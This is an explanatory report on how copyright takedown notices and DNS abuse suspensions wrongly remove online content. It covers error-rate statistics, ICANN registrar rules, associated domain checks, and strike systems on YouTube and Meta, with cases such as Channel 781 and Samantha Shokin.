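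Uploaders who dispute Content ID claims usually win. They disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, and 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.7 million, ended in their favour. But a win doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders typically win because the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. A claimant may do that because the claim was wrong, or because nobody at the company made the effort to defend it.

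These figures put only very loose limits on the error rate. If every successful dispute exposed a mistake and there were no other mistakes, 0.35% of Content ID claims would be wrong. That is almost certainly too low, unless a great many claimants dropped valid claims. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, 67% would be wrong, or 1.7 billion a year. That is far too high, because people mainly dispute the claims they expect to beat.

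In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the last stage of the process, where the rights holder had to sue or let the video stay up, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. This is only weak evidence that the rest were wrong. Lawsuits cost far more than most videos are worth, so a rights holder with a good case might also decide not to sue.

YouTube's data give some reason to doubt that people make claims more carefully than software does. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims that people made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through the web form were probably false claims of ownership, a rate of attempted abuse more than ten times that of its other copyright tools. The comparison isn't quite fair to people, because claimants may use manual claims for cases that software can't match, and nearly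 300,000 rights holders used the web form, while only 4,454 approved ones used Content ID. But the figures suggest that who has access to a tool can matter as much as whether a person or software makes the claim.

Reddit's reversals show how unstable such counts can be. Valid counter-notices from its users rose more than sixfold, from 34 out of 430 in the second half of 2025 to 221 out of 688 in the first half of 2026, while removals rose by 19%. More people may have objected, or more of them may have filled in the form correctly, because it's hard to believe that Reddit's removals became several times less accurate in half a year. Reddit restored 599 items in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.23% of the items it removed in that period, and this percentage would go up if Reddit simply made the form easier to use.

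### Mistakes that nobody reports

Owners can appeal a removal only if they know about it. In June 2026 an entity calling itself DRF Corporation, or someone using its name, told Google that an article in the trade publication Press Gazette had been copied from a Reddit post, which was about a different subject. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that the article immediately disappeared from Google's results. It was the second time this had happened to a Press Gazette story about the same company. Google did not notify the publication either time, and Press Gazette found out from search specialists who were following the story. Google restored both articles within days.

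Press Gazette had readers who check search rankings for a living. Had they not been watching, both articles could have remained in Google's data as successful removals. A hobbyist with a coffee website would probably notice a drop in visitors at most, and might attribute it to something else. Site owners who do discover a removal may still be deterred by the personal details that a counter-notice requires.

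Mistakes also become harder to find with time. When Ibosiola and colleagues looked up the domains from their 2017 complaints in July 2018, 22% no longer worked. They also followed two million freshly reported URLs that summer, and 19% of the pages stopped loading normally within a week of the complaint. Nobody can check whether those pages infringed anything, so accuracy studies have to examine pages while they are still up.

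### The 2013 sample

Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined the pages targeted by about 1,800 requests to Google Search, in a study published in full in 2016. They coded each request for defects and found that 4.2% targeted the wrong content and 28.9% had questionable features. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* describes several kinds of problem within the questionable group. In 7.3% of all requests, the use of the work had a reasonable claim to at least one element of fair use. In another 10.6%, the link led to a page of changing search results or a page that collected links from elsewhere, so it was difficult or impossible to tell what the sender was complaining about.

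The two main percentages are not equally reliable. Whether a link leads to the right film is close to a matter of fact, but whether a use might be fair is a legal judgement, and no court ruled on these cases. The 28.9% is therefore best read as the share of requests that a careful person would have wanted to look at again, not as a count of false complaints.

The estimate also has some sampling error. If the sample was random, the true share of wrong targets was probably between 3.3% and 5.1%, or about 3.5 to 5.5 million of the 108 million requests Google received over six months.

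*The Rise of the Robo Notice* says that Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests on average, so it refused 2.5%. Even if every refusal had caught a wrong target, Google would still have acted on wrong-target requests amounting to 1.7% of the total, or about 1.8 million in six months. This estimate is rough, since the average may not match the sampled months exactly. But it is a better guide to uncaught mistakes than anything in the published categories, because it is based on what was on the pages.

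Most of these mistakes did little harm. Nearly all the requests concerned file-sharing sites, where a link matched to the wrong film may well lead to a pirated copy of another one. Rights holders regard such mix-ups, and reports of dead links, as minor. The researchers partly agree, and say the risk to legitimate expression on such sites is fairly low. They worry more about vendors using the same methods on sites where most content is lawful.

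The sample is also 13 years old. Link-Busters, the biggest sender of 2025, mainly targets sites that distribute pirated books, and TorrentFreak says it has a good record on accuracy. The 4.2% figure could be too high for today's mix of complaints or too low for particular vendors.

### What a small error rate means at 14 million a day

If 0.1% of the 14 million URLs that senders report to Google each day are mistakes, that is 14,000 mistakes a day, or about 5 million a year. At 1%, it is 140,000 a day, or about 51 million a year. A vendor with either error rate could truthfully advertise at least 99% accuracy.

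The higher figure is plausible. If Link-Busters had made no mistakes in 2025, and all other senders had picked the wrong target as often as senders did in 2013, the overall error rate would have been about 1.5%.

If Google treated mistaken reports like all the others, it would remove the reported page in 54% of cases, or about 7,600 times a day at the lower error rate and 76,000 at the higher. The number of non-infringing pages removed is probably smaller, because Google catches many of the mistaken reports against well-known sites, and some mistakes only confuse one pirated work with another. If one in a hundred of these removals hit a non-infringing page, Google would still remove 76 such pages a day at the lower rate and 760 at the higher.

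The example also shows why successful appeals can't stand in for the error rate. To keep it simple, treat every mistake as a removal, and ignore appeals from people whose pages did infringe. The share of reports that end in a reversal is then

*reversal rate = error rate × share of victims who appeal × share of appeals that succeed.*

If there are 14 million reports a day and 70% of appeals succeed, a system in which 1% of reports are mistakes and 1% of the victims appeal will have 980 reversals a day. So will a system in which 0.1% of reports are mistakes and 10% of the victims appeal. Reversals are 0.007% of all reports in both systems, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. If a company published only its reversals, the public could not tell which system it was running, and the company might not know either.

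The formula also gives companies an incentive to make their appeal forms harder to find, since this can lower the reversal rate even if they make just as many mistakes.

### Keyword filters and generative AI

Vendors were sending automated complaints long before chatbots were available. The older programs use fixed rules. They search for a film title or a performer's name and report every address that contains those words. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* describes these programs, and some of their descendants are still in use.

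Mistakes caused by keyword matching are easy to recognise. *Tell Them To Bring Out The Whole Ocean*, a post on Lumen's blog, examines a notice sent on behalf of an adult performer. The notice listed a Sierra Club article and several news stories about the sea, apparently because their addresses contained the word "ocean". Google left the news stories in its results. TorrentFreak found more than two dozen Wikipedia pages among the more than 300 URLs in an adult film distributor's notice. They included entries on well-known pirate brands, and TorrentFreak thinks a keyword filter probably picked up the names.

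In both cases the method was inferred from the mistakes, without inspecting the software, but the inference is strong. No person who opened an article about the sea would take it for pornography, whereas a program that reads only addresses would make that mistake every time. Together with the 2013 sample, this is fairly good evidence that rule-based errors happen and come in recognisable types, and at least one study has measured how common some of them were.

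There is much less evidence on generative AI, meaning software that composes new text. A vendor could use it to decide which pages to report, or to write the notice after something else has picked the page. News coverage and company statements tend to call both uses "AI", but a mistake in choosing pages does far more harm than clumsy wording in a notice.

Enforcity is the best-documented case, but it's unclear what the AI did. Automattic calls the notices AI-generated, and Enforcity calls itself AI-powered. However, a short script could produce a search address with a performer's name filled in by pasting names into a template. One in ten of the requests in the 2013 sample already led to search results or similar pages, so this kind of mistake appears to predate the Enforcity notices, even if their text was new.

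It is also unclear whether a neural network flagged the missing article about virtual therapists. Red Hot Cyber blames neural networks for errors of this kind, but a keyword match could have produced the same result. A vendor's name, even one like Takedowns AI, doesn't show how its software chose the page.

None of these accounts gives an error rate for notices written by generative AI or compares those notices with older ones from similar vendors, so they don't show that generative AI has made complaints less accurate. A separate problem is that it may have made some complaints cheaper to send.

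Using language models to write notices could also make the existing statistics less useful. Automattic rejects many notices because they are incomplete, and language models are very good at completing forms. If vendors used one to fill every gap with fluent text, the rejection rate might fall even though the claims were no better, and staff would have to open the reported page to find the problem. But a model that read each page before reporting it would avoid mistakes like the ones with the ocean articles.

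Some automated tools already try to make checking easier. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces Anti-RIP, a system that looks for film and television piracy on Telegram. Its reports include supporting evidence and explain what the channel is doing, and recipients confirmed that this helped them decide what to act on. Over 61 days the system helped bring down 524 channels and 71 bots (automated accounts). That is a count of removals, so it has the same weakness as Enforcity's 95.6%. A mistake would also be serious, because each takedown removes a whole channel, including anything lawful in it.

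## Why can a registrar or registry not remove just one page?

As the itch.io outage showed, a registrar or registry can't take down one page without taking down everything else under the same domain name, because it controls only the name, not the pages.

### What suspension switches off

Suppose the hobbyist's coffee reviews are at coffee.example, and someone clicks a link to coffee.example/reviews/112. The browser needs the server's IP address before it can request the page, so it sends the domain name to a resolver, a lookup service that the visitor's internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries the registry to find which name servers hold the records for coffee.example, then queries one of those name servers for the IP address. The browser then connects to the host and requests /reviews/112.

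The registrar and the registry never see that last part of the address. For each domain, the registry publishes a short entry listing the domain's name servers, and the registrar keeps the entry up to date for its customer. Neither company has a record of review 112 to delete.

To suspend the domain, the registrar sets a status called clientHold, or the registry sets serverHold, the status that itch.io's founder saw. The registry then stops publishing the entry, and resolvers can no longer find the name servers. All 300 reviews become unreachable, as do subdomains such as forum.coffee.example, because resolvers find them through the same entry. Other people's mail servers can't find where to deliver the owner's email, and any app or payment service that connects to the site by name stops working. Resolvers keep old answers for a while, so some visitors lose the site later than others, and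 some regain it later if the suspension is lifted.

A registrar's other measures are just as broad. It can point the domain at different name servers, which sends every visitor elsewhere, or it can delete the domain. Many registrars also sell hosting, and one that hosts the coffee site could delete just the review. One that runs the site's name servers could switch off a single subdomain. A registrar that has only sold the name can do neither and, short of suspending the domain, can only ask the customer or the host to remove the page.

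### The duty to act on DNS abuse

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts with registrars have included a stronger duty to act on DNS abuse, which means malware, botnets (networks of infected computers that an attacker controls), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. When a registrar has "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse, it must promptly take the action reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. Copyright and trademark complaints don't trigger this duty, so a vendor that reports a fan page as phishing invokes a rule that would not otherwise apply.

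Evidence is actionable if the registrar has enough information readily available to make a reasonable decision. ICANN's advisory on the new rules gives the example of a screenshot of a phishing attempt, with the page's full address and the name of the bank it imitates. If a report lacks some of this, the registrar still has to investigate, and should consider what it can reasonably find out for itself, such as what is on the reported page.

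The contract also requires registrars to consider the cause and severity of the harm and the possible collateral damage. ICANN treats this as especially important for compromised domains, where an attacker has broken into a legitimate website and added a phishing page without the owner's knowledge. Suspending the domain may be the wrong response in that case, because it cuts off everything else on the domain too. The same applies when the abuse is on one subdomain.

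Two invented cases in the advisory show how the rule should work. In one, a five-day-old domain contains only a copy of a large bank's login page. The registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, the phishing page is on a subdomain of autobrand.tld, a three-year-old domain that a car dealership franchise uses for its company email and its franchisees' sites. The registrar decides that someone has probably broken into the site, leaves the domain running, and gives the owner a deadline for removing the page.

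Both outcomes seem right, and they depend partly on the domain's age. Age is a useful clue, but it also counts against every honest customer who has just started a website.

Registries have a similar duty, but a registry that finds DNS abuse can send the evidence to the registrar instead of acting itself. In another of the advisory's examples, a registry finds malware on one page of an otherwise legitimate site and alerts the registrar. The registrar contacts the owner, who fixes the site.

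The time limits in these examples are not binding, and "promptly" has no fixed meaning. But ICANN does enforce the duty. Within months of the change, it sent the first breach notice under the new rules to the .top registry for allegedly failing to act on phishing reports, according to Domain Incite's *First registry gets breach notice over new abuse rules*. A registrar that decides against suspension can defend that choice to ICANN by pointing to the collateral damage. The advisory doesn't mention any appeal for a customer whose domain has been suspended.

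### Phishing on shared domains

Domain-level action suits the five-day-old fake bank, because the attacker owns the whole domain and nobody else needs it. But a large share of phishing uses domains that the attacker doesn't own or that other people also need. Mohamed Hamed, founder of the phishing-detection company PhishEye, analysed 29,300 phishing indicators (URLs, domains and IP addresses) for CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. The indicators first appeared between 15 July and 20 October 2026, in public feeds or in PhishEye's own searches.

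| Where the phishing was | Indicators | Share | Would suspending the domain fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a domain of its own | 19,717 | 67.3% | Yes if the attacker registered it; often not if the attacker broke into someone else's site |
| On a hosting platform | 9,169 | 31.3% | No, because other customers share the domain |
| At a bare IP address | 414 | 1.4% | No, because there is no domain to suspend |

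Hamed gives the invented example of a phishing page at secure-login-update.pages.dev. Cloudflare owns pages.dev, and anyone can publish a site under it. If a bank looks up the domain's registrar and sends it a notice, the registrar can't remove the page without taking down every other site on pages.dev. Cloudflare can delete just the phishing page.

Google, Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub accounted for 83% of the platform-hosted phishing, and Google and Cloudflare alone for nearly two-thirds. A bank that learns how to report to these four companies can therefore report most of these pages to the company hosting them.

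The 31.3% figure depends on one company's choice of feeds. It also understates the problem, because Hamed's data can't separate domains that attackers registered from legitimate sites they broke into, and suspension would be a poor fit for many of those sites too. So suspension was the wrong tool for almost a third of these indicators (the platforms and the bare IP addresses), and possibly for many more.

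A registrar is unlikely to suspend pages.dev by mistake, because its staff will recognise the name. Smaller platforms don't have that protection. An employee who has never heard of the platform, or a program that doesn't check what the site is, may handle it like any other domain reported for phishing.

### A Google listing and a Radix suspension

Feedbagel's *The Risks of Using .online Domains* quotes from a February 2026 blog post by someone who lost a .online domain they had bought for a small project. Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist that Chrome and other browsers use to warn visitors about dangerous sites, listed the domain. Radix, the registry for .online, then put it on serverHold.

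Radix told the owner that the domain "has been suspended due to its blacklisting on Google Safe Browsing". It asked the owner to follow Google's instructions for getting off the list and to write back afterwards. ryan87, a member of the domain forum NamePros who had earlier had a 25-year-old family domain wrongly listed, explained why this advice was so hard to follow:

1. To see which pages Google objects to and ask for a review, the owner has to use Search Console, Google's service for people who run websites.
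2. Search Console first asks for proof that the person owns the domain. The usual proofs are a special record in the domain's DNS settings or a file on the website.
3. Google has to look up the domain to check either of these.
4. The domain is on hold, so the lookup fails and the owner can't prove ownership.
5. Radix won't lift the hold until Google removes the listing.

The owner might have avoided this by registering with Search Console before anything went wrong, but had seen no reason to, because the project was small and didn't need Google's analytics.

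The listing was gone within 40 minutes of the post appearing on the forum Hacker News. The owner thanked an "unknown Google hero". Someone at Google had probably read the post, although the timing is the only evidence for this. The owner then had to email Radix to ask it to lift the hold, and the site eventually came back. Breaking the deadlock seems to have taken publicity, which most people with a small project can't count on.

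Radix may have had a better route than the one it offered. *Abuse investigation by registries*, a help page from the registrar Openprovider, says that the owner of a wrongly flagged domain can use a web form to send Radix an explanation, which Radix will review. That would avoid the deadlock, because Radix wouldn't have to wait for Google. But ResellerClub's *What Is Radix TLD Server Hold Status* describes the same procedure as Radix's message, in which the owner must get the domain delisted before making a request to Radix. If the direct route exists, Radix's message should have mentioned it.

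Google has not explained the listing, so it isn't certain that it was a mistake, though the quick removal suggests it was. It's also unclear whether Radix looked at the website before suspending the domain. In its message, Radix gave no reason apart from the listing.

Radix's contract lets it act directly on a domain when it considers this appropriate. According to get.online's *Everything You Need to Know*, there are more than 4.9 million .online domains, so Radix has an obvious reason to use lists that others maintain. Google's list is probably right far more often than it is wrong, but a suspension does much more damage than a listing. A browser warning leaves the owner's email working, and a determined visitor can usually click past it. The warning also protects most of the people whom a suspension would protect. As far as its message shows, Radix shut the domain down completely without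 any evidence beyond the listing.

Safe Browsing listings can cover more than the suspicious page. ryan87 found that Google flagged a whole domain after a false alarm about one subdomain. *Google Safe Browsing Incident*, by ericselin, the founder of the hosting platform statichost.eu, reports that Google flagged the platform's entire domain for about six hours on 25 September 2025, which triggered browser warnings for customers' sites under it. If the registry had copied Google's decision, those sites would have gone offline, perhaps for much longer than six hours.

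Radix also suspends some domains before any abuse occurs. Openprovider says Radix looks for suspicious combinations of features, including trademarks in the name, the pattern of registrations, the customer's details and the name servers. This could stop a phishing campaign before it has any victims, but an owner whose domain is wrongly suspended has no page to fix and no report to answer. Some registries don't tell the registrar when they suspend a domain, so the owner may first ask for help from a registrar that doesn't know about the suspension.

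### A false positive rate of 0.01%

The .online owner's case got attention because it was a good story, and it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. XYZ Registry, which runs .xyz, says in *Addressing false positives with proactive review and collaboration* (2025) that "true false positives" make up less than 0.01% of the domains it suspends.

This may be an accurate count of the mistakes the registry has confirmed. But the company says it reviews a case when someone reports that a domain was wrongly flagged, so the figure probably leaves out owners who never complained, as counts of successful copyright appeals do. If 500 of 100,000 suspensions were mistakes and only nine owners convinced the registry, it could report an error rate of 0.009% when the real rate was 0.5%.

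Owners might have good reasons not to complain. Some .online names cost $0.99 for the first year, so an owner who hasn't built much on one may find it easier to buy another than to argue with a registry. Others may not know that the registry, rather than their host or registrar, is responsible.

The word "true" may also narrow XYZ's count of false positives. XYZ gives two examples of cases it resolved. One was a humorous project that an outside feed had flagged for spam even though it had no email function. In the other, bots had signed up false addresses to a project's mailing list, and the registry helped the owner fix it. XYZ calls the second problem genuine, so it presumably doesn't count it as a false positive, even though the owner was not trying to spam anyone. Owners of compromised websites could be missing from the count for the same reason. A suspension based on real abuse can still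 be far too broad, and a false positive rate doesn't measure that.

NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, publishes a broader measure. In April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains and paused 8,160 of them. It restored 350, or 4.29% of those it paused, which is more than 400 times XYZ's ceiling. The two companies count different things, since NiceNIC's 350 could include hacked sites that their owners had cleaned up as well as domains it should never have paused. But its figure does show how many customers got their domains back. Neither company reports results from checking a random sample of its suspensions, the obvious way to find mistakes that nobody has complained about.

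### 73 domains in one notice

So far the damage has stopped at one domain. A registrar can also act against a customer's whole account.

On 2 July 2026 Farzaneh Badii, who represents non-commercial internet users in an ICANN working group, sent the group an account of such a case, *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants* (2026). According to the account, a registrar disabled 73 domains with a single form notice and locked the customer's account. The notice said a review of the portfolio and "associated abuse reports" had shown the account to be high risk. It said the domains "appear to have been recently registered for the purpose of abuse", but not what kind of abuse, or what any particular domain had done. It also said the decision was "final and will not be reversed".

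At least four of the 73 domains reportedly did not belong to the customer and had never been in the account. Badii blames an error in the registrar's automated matching, which is plausible but not established. If the customer is right, the registrar either listed domains it hadn't suspended or took down at least four that belonged to other people, who may not have known why.

Badii did not name the registrar publicly, but offered to share its name, the notice and the list of domains on request. The public version is therefore a second-hand account of one side. It also doesn't show that the customer was innocent, since the notice mentions abuse reports, some of which may have been right. Badii reasonably points out that many of the names were short or consisted of dictionary words, as is common among people who buy domains to resell them, but a phisher could buy names like that too.

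The four misattributed domains are the strongest part of the case, because the registrar can check its own records to see whether a domain is in a customer's account. Whether a domain is being held for resale or for fraud is a matter of judgement, and a registrar might not want to argue about it with every customer. But by calling the decision final, the registrar refused to correct even mistakes about which domains were in the account.

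Other members of the working group were divided. Marc Trachtenberg, a lawyer from the group that represents intellectual property owners, thought the risk was minimal and said the evidence for it was "a few hypotheticals and one real one with no details". He also disputed Badii's claim that registrars lose almost nothing by suspending too much. Eberhard Lisse, from the group for country-code registries, replied that Badii had offered the details and that the risk was real. He thought anyone who registers 73 domains should know what they are getting into, but he called the registrar heavy-handed and wanted the policy to include some recourse. Ching Chiao, writing for business users, thought the choice between suspending one domain and suspending the whole account was outside the working group's remit.

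If Badii's account is accurate, this case shows that a registrar could take down a whole portfolio without giving a reason for each domain. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens.

### Associated domain checks

Badii's working group was writing rules for associated domain checks, in which a registrar that has confirmed abuse on one domain looks for other abusive domains held by the same customer. There is a good case for these checks because attackers often register domains in bulk, and ICANN's contract only requires registrars to evaluate the reported domain. An attacker with 50 phishing domains can lose one and keep using the other 49 until somebody reports each of them.

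GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings, proposes requiring registrars with actionable evidence of DNS abuse on one domain to investigate associated domains too. The proposal exempts compromised domains. ISPCP, which represents internet providers, had asked for hacked sites to be distinguished from malicious ones, warning that treating them alike "would produce unjust outcomes for innocent registrants". The exemption also covers a legitimate domain that someone else uses for abuse without the owner's consent, so a phishing page on Cloudflare's pages.dev should not lead to an investigation of the company's other domains.

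Deciding which domains belong together is the difficult part. GNSO suggests checking whether domains share an account or a customer, follow the same naming pattern, use the same name servers, or show other signs of a common campaign. No single sign is conclusive in every case. Suppose a web designer registers domains for 70 small businesses through one account, and one of the clients turns out to be a phisher. The shared account correctly shows that one person registered all 70 names, but it doesn't show what the other 69 clients are doing. The report warns about this risk, which it calls over-association, and lists resellers and privacy services as likely sources.

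An account-based check might catch the web designer's clients but miss a careful phisher. Chiao pointed out that a registrar friendly to criminals could advise them to move their unreported domains to separate accounts.

The proposal keeps investigation separate from punishment. A registrar would have to find out whether the associated domains are themselves being used for abuse, then choose a proportionate response. On Badii's account, the notice about the 73 domains would not meet this standard, since it gave no evidence about any of them individually. However, registrars "MUST" carry out the check but only "SHOULD" follow the warnings about over-association. The proposal neither requires nor forbids a review of a customer's entire portfolio.

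The eight recommendations in the August report also provide no way to contest a suspension, although the group's charter had asked whether there should be remedies for customers harmed by the checks. According to a transcript from GNSO (2026), members discussed draft text in May that acknowledged existing remedies might not be transparent enough, but some participants thought remedies for suspension belonged in a later policy process. Even the ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which wanted compulsory checks with time limits, had asked in March for safeguards and recourse for customers. Registrars would need records showing ICANN what they had checked and what they did about it, but they wouldn't have to show these to the customer.

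The report's human rights assessment predicts limited harm, partly because a check can begin only when there is actionable evidence. But that evidence concerns the first domain, and the people most at risk from a mistake are the owners of the other domains.

The checks are still voluntary. The GNSO Council started the process in December 2025, the working group began its discussions in March 2026, and the initial report came out on 18 August. A 40-day comment period followed, and the review of comments is due to begin at ICANN's meeting in Bali, according to CADE Project's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. The working group then has to finish its final report, and both the GNSO Council and ICANN's board have to approve the policy before it binds anyone. A plan that NCSG, the non-commercial users' group, presented in June scheduled the initial report for February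 2027 and had the final report reaching the Council by June 2027, so the working group is about six months ahead of schedule.

The recommendations could still change, although the members agree on most of them. Only the committee that represents individual internet users formally objected, both to the guidance on safeguards and to the planned review of the policy after two years. Some registrars already run associated domain checks under their own rules, with different methods, thresholds and safeguards.

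## How do a few false notices cost someone a channel or a place in search results?

A false complaint to a platform often does less damage than one to a registrar, because YouTube can remove one video and Facebook one post, while a registrar can only suspend a whole domain. But each complaint a platform upholds can also leave a strike against the account, and enough strikes will close it and remove everything else the owner has uploaded. A few decisions about single videos can therefore close a whole channel without anyone deciding that the owner deserves to lose it.

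Platforms have good reason to count strikes, since the DMCA makes safe harbour depend on a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Without such a policy, someone could keep uploading pirated films and risk losing only the films. But a strike shows only that the platform accepted a complaint, so a false complaint that is accepted counts as much as a true one.

### Claims, notices and strikes on YouTube

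YouTube has two copyright procedures that are easy to confuse.

| | Content ID claim | Takedown notice |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Usually, software matches an upload to a rights holder's file | Someone who claims to own the copyright, or an agent, sends a legal request |
| What happens to the video | The claimant blocks it, tracks it or takes its advertising money, in some countries or all | YouTube removes it if the request appears valid |
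| Effect on the account | Usually none | A strike |
| How to object | A dispute | A counter-notice under the DMCA |

A Content ID claim can still lead to a strike. YouTube warns in *Learn about copyright claims* that if an uploader disputes a claim without a valid reason, the copyright owner may ask for the video's removal, and a valid request brings a strike. Someone who objects to losing the advertising money from a holiday video risks a strike, which is much more serious. That may be another reason uploaders dispute so few claims.

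The first strike sends the uploader to "Copyright School", a course of four multiple-choice questions. After three strikes, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, the company may close the account and any associated channels, remove all the videos and bar the owner from creating new channels. A strike expires after 90 days if the uploader has completed the course, but the video returns only if the complainant retracts the claim or the uploader files a successful counter-notice.

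Some of the rules soften this. YouTube's *About copyright removal requests* explains that a complainant can schedule a removal, which gives the uploader seven days to delete the video or seek a retraction. But the uploader can't send a counter-notice until the removal takes effect, so the delay is more useful to uploaders who accept the complaint than to those who want to contest it. Members of the YouTube Partner Program, which lets channels earn money, also get seven days after a third strike before YouTube closes their channel. If uploaders send enough counter-notices to bring their strikes below three, YouTube puts the closure on hold, provided it has forwarded those counter-notices to the complainant.

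A three-strike limit protects a channel well against mistakes that happen independently. If a channel has 100 videos, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongfully removed in any 90-day period, the channel has almost a 1 in 10 chance of at least one wrongful strike in that period, but less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of three. This protection mostly disappears when one sender reports several videos for the same mistaken reason, because the mistakes then arrive together.

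### Three notices about fifteen videos

Channel 781 is a group of volunteer journalists who cover local affairs in Waltham, Massachusetts. Their YouTube videos include short excerpts of city government meetings recorded by the city's public access television station, Waltham Community Access Corporation. In September 2023, the station sent YouTube three takedown notices about fifteen of the group's videos. YouTube removed the videos and, under its three-strikes policy, temporarily disabled the whole account days before a local election.

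These facts come from Gedlu (2026), *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, a post for EFF, which represents the group in a suit against the station. A federal court ruled for the station in 2026.

The complaints seem to have rested on a single disagreement over whether volunteer reporters may reuse short clips from the station's footage of a public meeting. If the station was wrong about one video, it was probably wrong about most of them. Yet the disagreement led to enough strikes to put the group in the same category as someone who keeps uploading pirated films after repeated warnings.

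How the station divided its list may also have mattered. If YouTube gives one strike per notice, a single notice naming all fifteen videos would have removed the same material and left the account open. Vimeo, another video platform with a three-strikes rule, says it may group notices filed within a short period as one strike, which would help in a case like this. But Vimeo also says in its help pages that it automatically shuts down an account at the third strike, "without exception".

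A prompt counter-notice would probably not have restored Channel 781's election coverage before the vote, which was only days away, because the process takes at least two weeks. Videos restored after the election are much less useful to a channel that covers local politics.

### Samantha Shokin's recording

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and later put it on YouTube, where it drew about 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026 she noticed that it was gone. YouTube had taken the video down after a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright, as Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*.

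The song is in the public domain, so anyone may perform it. A recording of it can still have an owner, but the obvious owner of this one was the person who made it. Shokin sent two counter-notices and YouTube rejected both. In its last reply, YouTube said it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing one and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. "I can't get in touch with a human being," she told Gault. The company hadn't answered her email, and she couldn't find a working phone number.

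Because YouTube refused Shokin's counter-notices, Media Nov didn't have to do anything to keep the videos down. If YouTube had accepted and forwarded a counter-notice, Media Nov would have had to sue within about two weeks or the video would have been restored. The statute doesn't require the uploader to convince the host. Shokin's counter-notices may have lacked something the law does require, but YouTube's reply, as Gault quotes it, doesn't identify anything missing.

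Media Nov answered once Gault's outlet, 404 Media, had contacted it. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), the company blamed its silence on a spam folder and asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew its request, on the grounds that the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The video was back about 24 hours later. As with the .online domain, publicity resolved the case after the official procedure had failed.

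Media Nov said it intended to start legal proceedings and that it held "certain rights relating to the relevant musical content", in connection with an arrangement of the song that the composer Philip Koutev popularised in 1963. An arrangement of a folk song can have its own copyright, so the claim isn't absurd. But the company didn't answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint, and it asked for evidence about who owned the recording only after the recording had been offline for weeks.

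A simpler explanation may be that one of Media Nov's tracks sampled Shokin's recording, though this is a guess and Media Nov hasn't confirmed it. Shokin had learned earlier that Loopmasters was selling her recording in a sample pack, and that dozens of electronic tracks used her voice. (Loopmasters apologised and arranged royalties.) Media Nov told 404 Media that it runs 500 channels, and the ones the outlet looked at were full of AI-generated imagery and repetitive electronic music. If one of Media Nov's tracks contained the sample, matching software would correctly detect the shared passage, but the audio alone couldn't show which recording came first.

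Accounts of the case tend to describe the whole process as automated. The evidence for that is uneven.

| Step | Automated? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the video | Possibly | Media Nov advertises "AI-powered content recognition", but hasn't said how it found this video |
| Sending the request | Possibly | Media Nov also advertises automated takedowns |
| Approving the request | Probably | YouTube uses software for requests that look valid, and Gault says approval tends to be automatic |
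| Rejecting the counter-notices | Unknown | The quoted reply could be a standard message chosen by a person or by software |
| Withdrawing the request | Probably not | It followed an exchange of emails with a reporter |

YouTube explains in general how the approval step works. It trains machine-learning software on human reviewers' past decisions. The software handles a request alone only when it has high confidence that the request contains everything the law requires and isn't abusive, meaning a malicious attempt to remove content through a likely false claim of ownership. Otherwise, a trained reviewer decides. The company says this lets it respond quickly without losing accuracy. It received requests about more than 16 million videos in 2022.

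A request from Media Nov could pass both tests. It presumably had all the required parts, and it came from a music company with a website, a catalogue and hundreds of channels. According to corporate records, the company was founded in 2025, although it claims on its website to go back to 1996. A reviewer who compared those dates with the age of Shokin's upload might have become suspicious, but the law doesn't require a complainant to say when it was founded.

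### Strikes on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, gives less detail about how many complaints it takes to lose an account. Meta's *Intellectual Property* says it disables the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", the same phrase as in the US statute, but gives no number. Copyright, trademark and counterfeiting violations all count. Meta does publish a scale for breaches of its general content rules. Meta's *Restricting accounts* says nine strikes bring a 7-day ban on creating content and ten or more bring a 30-day ban. Without a similar scale for copyright, someone with four upheld complaints may not know how close they are to losing their account.

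Strikes can also arrive too quickly to work as warnings. In Bangladesh, volunteer groups use Facebook to archive photographs and videos of the July 2024 uprising, some of which prosecutors are using as evidence at the country's International Crimes Tribunal. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) reports that one group, The Red July, received eight to ten copyright strikes at once on its two main pages, which had about 300,000 and 125,000 followers. Meta suspended both pages almost immediately, and an administrator said this left no time to respond.

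Another group, the July Revolutionary Alliance, lost a page with about 547,000 followers on 15 February 2026. One of its founders says an account had threatened to bring down the whole page unless the group deleted certain posts. Within two days someone had filed complaints about roughly seven posts. Meta removed the posts, then suspended the page. In March it suspended the group's backup page too, but restored that one after several appeals.

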